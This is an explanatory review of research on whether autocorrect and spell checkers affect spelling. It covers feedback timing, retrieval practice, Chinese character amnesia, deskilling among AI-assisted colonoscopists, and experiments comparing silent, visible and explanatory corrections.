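The idea that withholding feedback might improve learning draws heavily on research on physical skills. In a 1992 review, Robert Bjork and Richard Schmidt, a specialist in motor learning, argued that frequent feedback can improve performance in training but reduce later retention. In one experiment by Schmidt's group, people practised a timed arm movement. Some learned their error after every attempt, while others got a summary only after a set of as many as 15. The people who waited longest did worst during practice but best two days later, when nobody got feedback.

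The usual explanation is that learners who get constant feedback rely on it to adjust their next movement and never learn to judge their movements themselves. This sounds a lot like overreliance on a spell checker, and it is probably the best argument from this research for withholding corrections. But the experiment compared immediate with delayed feedback, and the people who received summaries still found out about their errors later, so it doesn't show that learners can do without feedback altogether.

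Movements also provide their own feedback. People can feel how far and how fast an arm has moved, and with practice they can use that sensation to estimate their error. A writer who believes that "accommodate" has one m has no such signal, because the wrong spelling looks right. Pashler and colleagues accept that withholding feedback can help with motor skills, but conclude from their own results that it is likely to be counterproductive when people have to recall words or facts.

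### How long should the answer wait?

The experiments on failed guesses support waiting for an attempt before showing the answer. Researchers have argued for much longer about whether a further delay after the attempt helps, and the evidence is mixed.

In Butler and colleagues' second experiment, students remembered ten percentage points more when they saw the correct answer a day late. The five-point difference in the first experiment was not statistically significant. Butler and colleagues suggest that a delay might help students who answered correctly because seeing the answer later gives them a second study session, spaced apart from the first. Students who answered incorrectly might benefit because they have time to forget the wrong answer before they see the right one.

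A simpler explanation is that people who get feedback later have seen the answer more recently when they take the final test. Lu, Sales and Heffernan (2021), in *Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback on Learning*, suggest that this confound may have led researchers to favour delay prematurely. In Butler's week-long experiment, the final test came seven days after immediate feedback and six days after delayed feedback. That one-day gap probably can't explain all of the difference in results, but recency could matter a great deal in experiments that last an hour.

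Metcalfe, Kornell and Finn (2009), in *Delayed versus immediate feedback in children's and adults' vocabulary learning*, tested whether delayed feedback helps only because it comes closer to the final test. When they equalised the time between feedback and test, sixth-graders learning vocabulary still did better with delayed feedback. College students learning harder words did equally well either way, though they did better with delay when the time was left unequal. Both age groups learned more with either kind of feedback than with none. The difference between children and adults matters because most arguments for withholding corrections from adult writers start from practices in primary schools.

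Sometimes a delay removes the benefit of guessing. In *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012) repeated the "frog" and "pond" procedure but made people wait about nine and a half minutes for some of the answers. A wrong guess again improved memory when the answer came immediately, but when it was delayed, people remembered no more than if they had seen the pair once without guessing. This was partly because they remembered their own wrong guesses. On the final test they gave their original guess at a rate of 40%, compared with 9% for the word most people associate with the cue. When the researchers reversed the test, showing people "pond" and asking for "frog", guessing helped even after a delay, although immediate answers were still better.

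Delayed feedback may interfere less with learning a spelling than with learning a random word pair. Pairing "frog" with "pond" rather than "toad" is arbitrary, whereas "accommodate" has a correct spelling that most writers have seen before. Kornell found in 2014 that trying to answer meaningful questions improved learning even when feedback came later. A 2017 paper by Vaughn, Hausman and Kornell reports, as its title puts it, that retrieval attempts help "regardless of time spent trying to retrieve". If this holds for spelling, a tool would only need to wait long enough for the writer to make a genuine attempt, perhaps a few seconds.

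According to Butler and colleagues, a 1988 meta-analysis by James and Chen-Lin Kulik found that delayed feedback was generally better in the laboratory and immediate feedback was often better in real classes. *Provision of Feedback During Preparation For Academic Testing* (Dihoff, Brosvic and Epstein, 2004) found that when students took practice tests before real exams, only immediate feedback improved their learning.

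Butler and colleagues think attention may explain the conflict. Laboratory participants have to look at each delayed answer for a fixed time, which was ten seconds in Butler and colleagues' experiments. Students who get back a marked test may glance at the grade and skip most of the answers. In several classroom studies, including the one by Dihoff and colleagues, students given immediate feedback had to keep answering until they were right, so they couldn't ignore the feedback.

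Delayed feedback can improve learning in a real course. *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* describes two experiments in a college engineering class, where students received feedback on weekly homework either right after the deadline or a week later. Those who waited did better on exam problems that were new but used the same concepts, yet they believed that immediate feedback had helped them most. Even the "immediate" feedback arrived after students had finished the assignment, so the experiments do not show the effect of correcting each mistake as students make it.

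There is a good case for having adult writers make an attempt before they see the answer, but a weak case for making them wait much longer after that. A list of corrections at the end of a document might teach slightly more than corrections along the way if the writer reads it, but many writers would just press "accept all".

### Practising spellings and seeing misspellings

Most research on desirable difficulties is not about spelling, but Pan, Rickard and Bjork (2021) connect the two in *Does Spelling Still Matter—and If So, How Should It Be Taught?*, a review of about a century of work. They conclude that schools should teach spelling explicitly and use low-stakes practice tests. In a typical practice test, the pupil studies a word, covers it, writes it from memory and checks the result. Pupils using *The Horn-Ashbaugh Speller*, a popular American textbook from 1920, covered, wrote and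 checked each word three times and were tested on the same words again a month later.

This is retrieval practice, which means learning by trying to recall something from memory instead of seeing it again. Pupils get no help during the attempt but see the correct spelling a few seconds later, so the method is a form of delayed correction.

Pan and colleagues describe three classroom experiments by Jones and colleagues (2016) that compared self-corrected tests with "rainbow writing", in which children copy words several times in different colours. First- and second-graders who tested themselves spelled the words better a day or five weeks later. Among first-graders, the improvement was more than 300% greater than with rainbow writing. The children also preferred the tests by about three to one. This is surprising because many schools have dropped spelling tests, saying that pupils dislike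 them.

Practising individual words may not improve someone's spelling overall. In a 2017 study by Dymock and Nicholson, New Zealand third-graders spent ten weeks either practising word lists, partly by covering and rewriting the words, or learning rules such as when to double a consonant. Both groups spelled the practised words equally well, but the children who learned rules did better on new words that followed those rules. Pan and colleagues point out that only one group had been told the rules, so the comparison was somewhat uneven. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect that retyping "accommodate" will help a writer spell "committee".

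As of 2021, according to Pan and colleagues, nobody had run a controlled experiment on whether guessing the spelling of unstudied words helps people learn them better once they see the answers. Rieben's experiment with five-year-olds is close, but those children could not yet read. Applying the trivia and word-pair results to adult spelling therefore requires some extrapolation.

Leaving errors on the screen may also harm spelling, because people can pick up misspellings from seeing them. The psychologist Alan Brown reported in 1988 that students spelled words less accurately after working with misspelled versions of them. In *Reading student essays may be hazardous to your spelling* (1990), Jacoby and Hollingshead found that people who had read a word misspelled were less likely to spell it correctly later, while reading the correct spelling helped. A plausible reason is that writers often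 judge a spelling by whether it looks familiar, and reading a misspelling makes it more familiar. These experiments don't establish that the harm lasts for months, or that seeing "accomodate" once more affects someone who has written it that way for years.

This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong guesses help people learn, but participants in the guessing experiments saw the right answer after each error. Similarly, in the research on invented spelling, children who eventually saw the correct spelling did not find it harder to learn. Misspellings are most likely to do harm when no correction follows. If so, silent correction helps in a way its critics tend to overlook, by removing the misspelling before the writer has had much chance to look at it.

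### What the theory predicts for writing tools

A writer who types "accomodate" has already made what memory researchers call an unsuccessful retrieval attempt. An underline with the correct spelling in a menu then provides immediate feedback, similar to the procedure that improved learning in Kornell, Hays and Bjork's experiments. Visible correction therefore doesn't take away the writer's first try, so the case for withholding it depends on whether a second try adds something.

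The predictions depend on what the writer knows. In the table, a half-remembered word is one the writer could spell correctly with some thought, and a wrongly learned word is one the writer confidently misspells.

| Treatment | Half-remembered word | Wrongly learned word |
|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | Little learning, since the writer may not see the result | The error survives, though it leaves the screen quickly |
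| Visible correction | Some learning, if the writer reads the correction | Substantial learning, if the writer reads the correction |
| Flag only | More learning if the second try succeeds | Little learning, and perhaps a new error |
| Delayed correction | Probably the most learning | Substantial learning, mainly from the answer |
| Full withholding | Learning when the writer happens to get it right | The writer practises the error |

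Silent correction does poorly because the feedback never really reaches the writer. It may also weaken the attempt itself, since someone who knows the phone will fix a word has little reason to think about how many m's it has, and so may hardly try to retrieve the spelling. Predictive text should be worse still, because it can remove the attempt altogether. The theory implies that each use of either kind of software misses a chance to strengthen the memory of a spelling, not that it erases that memory.

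The effect of visible correction depends a lot on attention. Participants in the experiments looked at the answer for five or ten seconds and had nothing else to do, while a writer in the middle of a sentence may click on the menu and move on in under a second. The theory would support small changes that still show the answer but require some work, such as showing the correct spelling and then hiding it before the writer types it. This would be a brief version of the exercise in the *Speller*.

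The theory and the experiments agree least about flagging errors without correcting them. The Bjorks' account supports this treatment for half-remembered words, because the writer has to retrieve the spelling and has a realistic chance of success. If the underline disappears when the word is right, the writer also gets confirmation. But for someone who doesn't know the spelling, a flag gives as little help as the word "incorrect" gave the students of Luganda. A few failed tries would also expose the writer to several misspellings instead of one. A flag-only tool that couldn't distinguish between the two cases would help good spellers more than weak ones.

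Delayed correction avoids this problem by giving the writer a second try and then the answer. It should work best overall, but its lead over visible correction should be smaller than advocates of difficulty might expect. The second try matters most when the writer can succeed at it. When the writer firmly believes the wrong form is right, most of the benefit should come from seeing the right one, which visible correction also provides. Butler and colleagues' test of repeated answering also gives reason to doubt that extra attempts add much.

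Withholding all correction should strengthen spellings the writer can already produce, as the students' gains from unmarked tests suggest. But it should also strengthen the writer's errors, because someone who types "accomodate" twenty times without being corrected practices recalling the wrong spelling each time.

A writer who makes a slip should learn nothing from any of the five treatments, because they already knew the correct spelling and could easily recall it. The Bjorks expect practice to add least when recall is that easy.

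Even a well-designed tool would have to get people to accept the difficulty, because a writer can switch keyboards, whereas a course can make students wait a week for feedback. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, note that better methods of learning can go against learners' intuitions. In their 2020 paper, they admit that they once thought, somewhat naively, that showing people the benefits would be enough. The engineering students preferred immediate feedback even though the delay improved their exam results.

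The research on practice also suggests that a single correction teaches little, however well timed. The *Speller* repeated each word several times in a week and again a month later. A spell checker covers "accommodate" only when the writer uses it, which might be twice a year. Software could instead keep a list of the words a person repeatedly misspells and quiz them on those words at intervals, outside the document. This would be closer to the methods Pan and colleagues recommend than any change to the red underline, and it wouldn't require withholding help from someone trying to finish an email.

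## Do people lose the ability to spell when software corrects them?

Memory research predicts that someone who lets a phone correct every word will miss a lot of useful practice, but it doesn't show that anybody's spelling has become worse as a result. Finding out requires evidence about people who have used these tools for years and a clear definition of "worse."

### Three kinds of trouble with one word

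An adult who has trouble spelling "accommodate" on a handwritten form may have lost the spelling or never learned it, and only the first is skill atrophy. A milder possibility is that the person still knows the word but has to try two versions on scrap paper before recalling the right one. Each possibility needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People never learn the spelling | Learners who start out with correcting software do worse on unaided tests than similar learners who start without it |
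| Adults lose a spelling they had | Adults misspell words on an unaided test that they spelled correctly on an earlier one, and heavy users of autocorrect do so more often |
| Adults keep the spelling but recall it more slowly | The same adults take longer than they used to, or need a hint, but still get the word right |

To study atrophy convincingly, researchers would dictate several hundred words to a large group of adults, who would write them by hand. A randomly chosen half would then turn autocorrect off for a year or more, and everyone would take the test again. Without that comparison, a decline might just reflect age or a change in how much people read. The second test would need some new words, because even an unmarked test gives people practice. Timing each answer would detect slower recall. The researchers could also show people the words they had missed and test them again a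 week later, since the Bjorks' theory predicts that people quickly relearn what they once knew well.

No study of autocorrect appears to have come close to this. Most of the research tests people once.

### Dictation tests and student essays

Saadi and Abdullah (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of Keyboard Prediction Tool*, gave a dictation test to 40 students of English at Soran University in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. The students wrote eight sentences by hand, each with at least one hard word, and said whether they used word prediction on their phones. The 28 who used it misspelled an average of 25.5 words, compared with 21.6 for the others. Among the prediction users, 24 misspelled "accommodated", as in "accomodited" and "acamodaded", and all 28 misspelled "archaeologists".

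Saadi and Abdullah call the effect of prediction "shockingly negative", but their data can't support that. They did not test the students' spelling before the students started using prediction, and they report no significance test for the four-word difference between such small groups. Weak spellers may also be more likely to turn prediction on. Year of study made a much bigger difference than prediction. First-year students misspelled about 31 words and fourth-year students 20, so a few more first-years among the prediction users could alone explain the gap. The students were also learning English, and many had probably never known how to spell "archaeologists", so the test is at most evidence about how people learn to spell words, not about whether they lose spellings they already know.

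Lekamge and Smith, in *Impact of Auto-Correction Features in Text-Processing Software on the Academic Writing*, compared writing samples from first-year students, third-year students and postgraduates, all learning English as a second language. The first-years made fewer spelling and punctuation errors. Lekamge and Smith conclude that long reliance on Microsoft Word's corrections weakens people's English. The academics and postgraduates they interviewed also described a loss of confidence in writing.

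But the three groups were different people, who may have had different schooling or written about harder subjects. The first-years were also better at structuring paragraphs and varying their sentences, which Word did not automate, so the groups probably differed for some reason other than Word.

In Soran, the more advanced students spelled better, while Lekamge and Smith found the reverse. Both pairs of researchers still concluded that software was doing harm. Because each person was tested only once, almost any pattern of results could seem to support that conclusion.

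Andrea Lunsford and Karen Lunsford published a well-known count of the errors in American students' essays in 2008. The students had written those essays with the usual tools, so even a change in such counts from one decade to the next would reveal little about what students could do alone.

### Character amnesia

The best-measured case of literate adults failing to write words they know comes from Chinese. Most people in mainland China type by sound. To write 语 ("language"), they type "yu" and pick the character from a list that also includes the characters for "fish", "rain" and "jade". This requires them to recognise the character but not to remember its strokes. Many then find they can't write a character by hand. The Chinese phrase for this means roughly "pick up the pen, forget the character", and researchers writing in English call it character amnesia.

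Character amnesia has caused a lot of public worry, much of it based on weak evidence. In a 2013 survey by the newspaper *China Youth Daily*, nearly 99% of about 2,500 respondents said it had happened to them. But almost everyone forgets a character at some point, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens or whether it has become more common. In *Reassessing the Evidence of Chinese “Character Amnesia”*, Almog (2018) argued that most of the empirical support cited for it was unreliable or invalid, but did not dismiss the problem and thought growing reliance on digital technology was its most likely cause.

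Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) provided better measurements in *Character amnesia in Chinese handwriting*, which analysed a large database of characters that university students had written from dictation. Amnesia, or forgetting how to write a character, occurred with about 42% of the characters but in only about 6% of attempts.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A stroke-level large-scale database of Chinese character handwriting and the OpenHandWrite_Toolbox*, found a similar rate of forgetting. They asked 42 native speakers of Mandarin, aged 19 to 22, to write 1,200 characters each. The participants heard each character in a familiar word, wrote it on a tablet and then saw the correct form. They reported whether they had written it correctly, had known which character was meant but forgotten how to write it, or had not known which was meant. Helpers who checked the handwriting agreed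 with these reports almost 98% of the time. The average rate of forgetting was about 5% per character, but the most frequently forgotten character had a rate of 59%. People were more likely to forget characters that were rare, learned late in childhood or made up of many strokes, and those whose parts gave little clue to the pronunciation.

These are good measurements of how often young adults forget characters, but they don't show a decline. Nobody has a comparable rate from before keyboards, and people would forget rare, complicated characters in any era. Chinese pupils learn characters by writing them out many times, so the participants could probably write most of the forgotten ones at school, though they may never have learned some of them well.

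The evidence that typing is to blame comes from comparing people who type different amounts. In *Tip-of-the-Pen Effect in Chinese Written Production*, a review of this research, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that people who type more and write less by hand are more likely to fail to recall a known character. Disuse could explain this, but people who find handwriting hard may also choose to type more. Lin and colleagues describe the failure as temporary, much like having a word on the tip of one's tongue. If they are right, people with character amnesia often still know the character but can't retrieve it at that moment.

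Their review also reports that people who read more forget fewer characters. This is mildly reassuring about autocorrect, which at least gives the writer correct spellings to read.

### Why typing English may do less harm

Someone who types "accommodate" on an ordinary keyboard has to try to produce its letters in order before autocorrect can fix them. Typing English therefore still exercises spelling, while typing Chinese by sound barely exercises a person's memory for strokes. The closest English equivalent is predictive text, where the writer also only has to recognise the right word.

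An alphabet also lets people spell a word by its sound when they forget the details. An English writer can put "acomodate", and any reader will understand it. A Chinese writer who has forgotten a character may not be able to write anything, and Xu and colleagues told participants to draw a circle when this happened. If autocorrect made people worse at English spelling, they would most likely forget the details that sound doesn't settle, such as double letters, silent letters and unstressed vowels. They would make more errors but would rarely be unable to write a word.

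The Chinese figures therefore give a rough upper limit for autocorrect's effect on English spelling. If young adults whose keyboards require almost no memory of strokes forget roughly one character in twenty, autocorrect has probably caused less forgetting than that among English writers of the same age. The comparison is loose because the two tasks differ in many ways. The Chinese participants were also only a few years out of school, where they had to write by hand. A sixty-year-old who has typed for three decades might do much worse, but these experiments did not test anyone like that.

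### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The strongest evidence that an AI tool can weaken a skill adults already have comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots, much as a spell checker underlines words. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

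Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. After its introduction, the system was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done on "off" days in the three months after.

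The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower.

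Unlike the spelling studies, this study measured the same people's unaided performance before and after they used the tool. But it had no comparison group of similar doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and lists seasonal variation, general trends over time and changes in patient mix as other possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues themselves warn about selection bias and confounding. They also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination.

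Even if AI did cause the drop, "atrophy" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors still worked without AI on many days, so they had not stopped practising, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. According to Scientific American, the researchers say AI can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor used to waiting for a box on the screen may look less carefully when no box can appear. That would be a change of habit, which could set in much faster than forgetting and might be easier to reverse.

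A newer trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

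| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | not compared here | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the two unaided phases. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but without it they found about as many as they had before, after adjustment for differences between patients. Using the AI apparently hadn't improved or harmed their unaided skill.

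The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so a moderate decline remains possible. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and people who barely rely on a tool are unlikely to get worse without it. Still, the trial is the better test of lasting loss because it followed doctors for longer and took the AI away completely. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that confirming deskilling will take more research.

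Finding polyps during a colonoscopy depends heavily on attention, while spelling "accommodate" depends on memory. Proofreading is the closest equivalent in writing to looking for polyps. Someone used to red underlines may stop rereading their own text, and so miss errors on paper in words they can spell. If the Polish result is real, it gives more reason to worry about writers not proofreading than about writers forgetting how to spell.

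### Deskilling as a neglected AI risk

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) think the AI industry should take this kind of harm much more seriously. In *Brainrot*, they argue that work on AI safety has concentrated on hate speech, harmful content, false information and malicious use, and has largely ignored how relying on AI affects people's own abilities. They searched the technical documents for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the papers from leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 conference papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling.

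Their explanation is fairly persuasive. A tester can spot a slur or instructions for making a weapon in a single answer, but a loss of writing skill would build up over months, outside the conversation. A company that discouraged people from relying on its product would also lose business. The same applies to autocorrect. A keyboard maker can easily measure whether a correction was right, but has little reason to find out whether its customers can still spell.

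The counts probably overstate the neglect somewhat, because Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for keywords and could have missed papers that describe related problems in other words. But one can argue that researchers should look for deskilling without proving that it is widespread.

Their description of the harm as an immense threat is less well supported. They acknowledge that most of the studies they rely on surveyed people once and asked them to assess themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether AI caused the problem. Several of the other studies are about people who learned less of a new skill, not people who lost an old one. They also write that exposure to AI substantially reduced the Polish doctors' abilities, whereas Budzyń and colleagues say only that it might have. Pedersen's trial came out a few weeks later.

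Chalkidis and Søgaard accept some help from machines. They cite the calculator as a tool that does little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic, and they used Grammarly to check the spelling in their own paper. For adults who already spell well, autocorrect may be more like a calculator than like a chatbot that writes the essay. As a remedy, they propose an assistant that sometimes asks the user questions instead of answering at once, though they say this still needs testing.

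### How well established is atrophy from autocorrect?

The evidence that autocorrect makes adults lose spellings they once knew is very weak. Nobody seems to have measured the same adults' unaided spelling before and after years of using it, and the studies that come closest tested learners only once. Slower recall is perhaps more likely, given how Lin and colleagues describe character amnesia, but researchers have not tested that in autocorrect users either. The claim that some people never learn certain spellings is easier to believe, because it requires only that they not notice a correction. Short experiments with spell checkers can test part of this claim.

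This does not show that autocorrect is harmless, because a slow decline in spelling could easily go unnoticed while the software corrects the mistakes. Character amnesia makes such a decline plausible, since it shows that educated people can be unable to write a word they read every day. The risk is probably greatest for words that people seldom write and only half know, and for people who accept predictions instead of typing words out. An adult who reads a lot and types most words in full is probably at little risk.

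Keyboard makers may be in the best position to study whether autocorrect weakens people's spelling. With users' consent, they could record what people type before the software changes it, and check whether the same person misspells "accommodate" more often after five years. An increase in errors could reflect carelessness rather than forgetting, because people type carelessly when they expect their mistakes to be corrected. A short yearly dictation with correction switched off would help to separate the two.

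## Do writers learn more when a correction is silent, shown or left to them?

If silent correction stops people from learning spellings, people who practise with autocorrect should do worse on an unaided test than people who practise with a spell checker that shows them their errors. Experiments with adults writing English found almost no difference between the two tools, while one with adults learning Spanish found some sign that people learned less with autocorrect. In both cases, the people who learned most saw the right spelling and then had something more to do or read.

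### Autocorrect against a menu of spellings

Fleming ran five experiments with the same basic design. Participants copied short passages full of misspellings, such as "freind" and "goverment", and corrected what they could. They worked first without help, then with a spelling tool, and then without help again. The passages stayed the same, so the last round showed how many of the misspelled words people had learned to spell.

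Fleming expected the spell checker to teach more than autocorrect, because its users have to choose a replacement for each underlined word. The first experiment seemed to confirm this. Eighteen students used either the autocorrect or the spell checker in Microsoft Word on passages with 27 misspellings. In the last round, the spell-checker group left 36.9% fewer errors than the autocorrect group, after adjusting for each person's starting performance (rate ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.92). The interval is wide, so the true advantage could be large or quite small. The difference was no longer significant when the students met the same words in a new passage.

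But everyone who used autocorrect still had at least two errors left in the round with help, while most spell-checker users had none. The autocorrect group had therefore seen fewer correct spellings to learn from, which could explain the result even if people learn nothing by choosing from a menu.

Fleming designed the next three experiments to remove this difference. The new autocorrect had a small dictionary and replaced every word with the closest match in it, so it nearly always produced the right word. Participants also had to get at least 90% of the words right while they had help. In the second experiment, which had 22 participants, the spell-checker group ended up with 1.04 times as many correct words as the autocorrect group. The confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 1.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some people got every word right, which suggests that the words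 were too easy to show a difference between the tools.

The third experiment used 60 words from a spelling bee for adults and added a group that had no help in the middle round. Among the 56 participants, autocorrect users finished with 1.82 times as many correct words as the group without help, and spell-checker users with 2.24 times as many. The two tools did not differ significantly. In the fourth experiment, with 36 people, the spell checker offered only one spelling, so nobody could pick a wrong one. The two tools led to almost exactly the same number of correct words, for both common and difficult words. For the difficult words, though, the data were compatible with anything from about a quarter fewer correct words with the spell checker to a third more.

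Writers therefore seem to learn little more from choosing a word from a menu than from being given it, at least in a test of this kind. This may be because choosing requires only a vague recognition of the right spelling. The experiments were too small to rule out a moderate difference, but they don't support the idea that writers learn to spell by clicking on a spell checker's suggestion.

Blázquez-Carretero and Woore found more reason to worry about autocorrect. They randomly assigned 107 adults on summer courses in Spain to write in Word, in a plain text editor, or with the spell checker that explains errors. On five consecutive weekdays, the learners spent about ten minutes typing out 17 spoken sentences, which contained 26 spelling patterns that learners of Spanish often get wrong. Word autocorrected errors in half of these patterns and underlined errors in the other half, offering a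 menu of alternatives. The following Monday, 82 of the learners took an unaided test, mostly with new words that followed the same patterns.

The Word group improved significantly on the patterns that Word underlined, with an effect size of 0.70 (the average improvement divided by the spread of individual improvements). On the patterns that Word autocorrected, the effect size was only 0.32, and the improvement was not significant. Learners in the plain text editor did not improve significantly on either set of patterns, with effect sizes of 0.36 on the first and 0.23 on the second. This fits the worry about unnoticed repairs raised by Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, who suggest that language learners turn autocorrect off.

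This advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. One improvement was significant and the other was not, but the researchers did not test whether the two differed. Word also autocorrected and underlined different kinds of errors. Nearly all the errors it autocorrected were missing accent marks, as in "psicologo" for *psicólogo*, while most of those it underlined involved wrong letters, such as a double s in *posible*. An accent may be easier to overlook, whether the learner or the software adds it. But learners whose software explained their errors also improved a lot on the accent patterns, so those patterns were not too hard to learn in a week.

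The two sets of experiments may have produced different results because the participants were paying attention to different things. Fleming's participants knew that every passage contained misspellings and that they had to fix them, so they were probably watching when "freind" changed to "friend". Fleming also admits that the opening round without help may have encouraged people to learn from the tool. The Spanish learners were listening to sentences and typing them, so they had more to think about than spelling. Autocorrect might teach people about as much as a menu does when they are watching for corrections, but much less when they are busy writing. If so, the Spanish experiment is the better guide to ordinary life, since few people watch their phone to see what it changes.

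The tests also differed. Fleming tested people on words the tool had corrected, while the Spanish learners mostly had to spell new words. Someone who briefly sees "friend" may be able to spell it a few minutes later. To spell *biólogo* after seeing *psicólogo*, a learner has to notice the accent and realise that it belongs to the ending.

### Do people learn from autocorrect at all?

Fleming found, surprisingly, that autocorrect users learned much more than people who had no help. Fleming contrasts this with research on satellite navigation and on storing facts in a computer, where people who used the technology learned less. The suggested explanation is that people easily learn spelling by seeing correct answers, which spelling tools supply. Autocorrect leaves the correct word on the screen, whereas a driver who hears "turn left" never sees the map.

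The comparison somewhat favors autocorrect over GPS, though. In one of the GPS studies, the comparison groups had a map or had already walked the route, so they also had the information they needed. Fleming's group without help had no source of correct spellings, and participants were told not to look words up elsewhere. A fairer test would compare autocorrect with a dictionary. Fleming showed that people learn more from a silent correction than from no answer, but not that they learn as much as they would by finding the answer themselves.

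However, the third experiment is evidence against withholding correction entirely. Most people who got no help spelled about as many words correctly in the last round as in the first, even after an extra round of trying to repair the same misspellings. They could not work out through practice how to spell words they had never learned. The words were difficult, like those in a spelling bee, so the experiment is weaker evidence about spellings that people half remember.

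To qualify, participants with a tool also had to reach the 90% mark in the middle round, but Fleming dropped this requirement for people without one. The rule may have screened out some careless participants only from the groups with a tool, which could exaggerate the benefit of help. This difference probably can't explain why autocorrect users got nearly twice as many words right.

### Showing the answer and leaving the typing to the writer

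In the fifth experiment, Fleming tested whether a tool could teach more than the correct spellings alone would. Fleming divided the 126 participants among seven conditions, with about 18 people in each. One group got no help in the middle round. Another copied passages with no misspellings, so they saw and typed every correct word without having to find errors. The other five groups used different tools on the misspelled passages.

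The people who copied a corrected text finished with 2.34 times as many correct words as the group that got no help. The ratio was 2.81 for an ordinary spell checker with a menu, 2.94 for ordinary autocorrect, and 2.84 for a tool that autocorrected words and highlighted them in light blue. None of these three tools did significantly better than copying.

The last two tools were spell checkers that left the typing to the user. The one that made people retype the whole word had a ratio of 3.38, which was also not significantly better than copying. The one that made people repair the misspelling on the screen had the highest ratio, 3.77. Its users were the only group to do significantly better than the copying group, getting about 1.6 times as many words right. They were also the only group to beat the copying group on the same words in a new passage.

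Fleming's explanation is that people who repair a misspelling can compare it with the right form and see exactly what is wrong. Someone who changes "occassion" to "occasion" has to find the extra s and delete it. Neither clicking on the right word nor copying it requires this comparison. When people made the repair themselves, the wrong form stayed in view longer than with any other tool that gave the answer, but they still learned the right one. This fits the earlier evidence, which suggests that misspellings do most harm when no correction follows.

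The result deserves some caution because only the comparison with copying was significant, not those with the other tools. The repair group got only about 1.3 times as many words right as the autocorrect group, a smaller gap than the non-significant one between the retyping and copying groups. The gap between the repair and retyping groups was smaller still, so it is too early to say that the misspelling must stay on the screen. A safer reading is that making people type the correction is promising, and that having them click on it adds little.

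iPhone and Android keyboards now mark the words they change. If people fail to learn from autocorrect because they do not notice it, highlighting the corrections should help. The blue highlights in Fleming's experiment made no difference, but the participants may already have been watching for corrections. People absorbed in writing a message might benefit more, or they might ignore the mark. Fleming's result shows only that drawing attention to a correction does not always make it more memorable.

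### Adding the reason for a spelling

Learners in the Spanish experiment improved most when they were told why a spelling was wrong. Those who saw the correct form with a short rule and some examples cut their errors on the 26 patterns from an average of 11.0 to 4.7. Word users went from 11.7 to 8.4, and learners without a spell checker from 10.5 to 8.8. After adjusting for the first test, Blázquez-Carretero and Woore found that the group with explanations did significantly better than both other groups, with effect sizes of 0.88 and 1.08. The Word group did not do significantly better than the group without help.

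The explanations did not take much time. Learners averaged 10 minutes and 43 seconds per exercise with the explanatory tool, compared with 11 minutes and 34 seconds in Word and 10 minutes and 5 seconds in the plain editor. These differences were not significant. The learners timed themselves, but even if their timings were far off, this would still be a quick way to teach.

A rule applies to more than one word, which helps explain why the group did so well on new words. Someone who learns that Spanish words do not contain a double s can spell *posible* correctly and avoid the same mistake in *agresión*. The three groups did not differ significantly on errors outside the 26 patterns, so learners seem to have acquired the rules they were shown rather than a general ability to spell Spanish.

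The benefit may also depend on the language. Spanish spelling is regular enough for a one-line rule to settle many cases. In English, a note that "accommodate" has two c's and two m's would only repeat the correct spelling. Explaining the double letters would require a discussion of Latin prefixes, which a writer might reasonably not want to stop and read. The results do not show that an English spell checker with explanations would work as well for adults who grew up with English.

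In *Building a pedagogic spellchecker for L2 learners of Spanish*, Blázquez-Carretero (2023) examined whether such a tool could work on learners' own writing. The prototype has 379 explanations, which together cover 25,609 possible misspellings. Blázquez-Carretero chose the errors from a large collection of learners' essays and tried to discard slips. A misspelling counted as a knowledge error if a learner made it at least half of the times they used the word. If a learner had used the word only once, the same misspelling had to appear in the work of at least two people. Errors that broke a regular spelling pattern were included whether or not they met these tests. Software could apply a similar test to one person's writing and give lessons only on the words that person repeatedly gets wrong.

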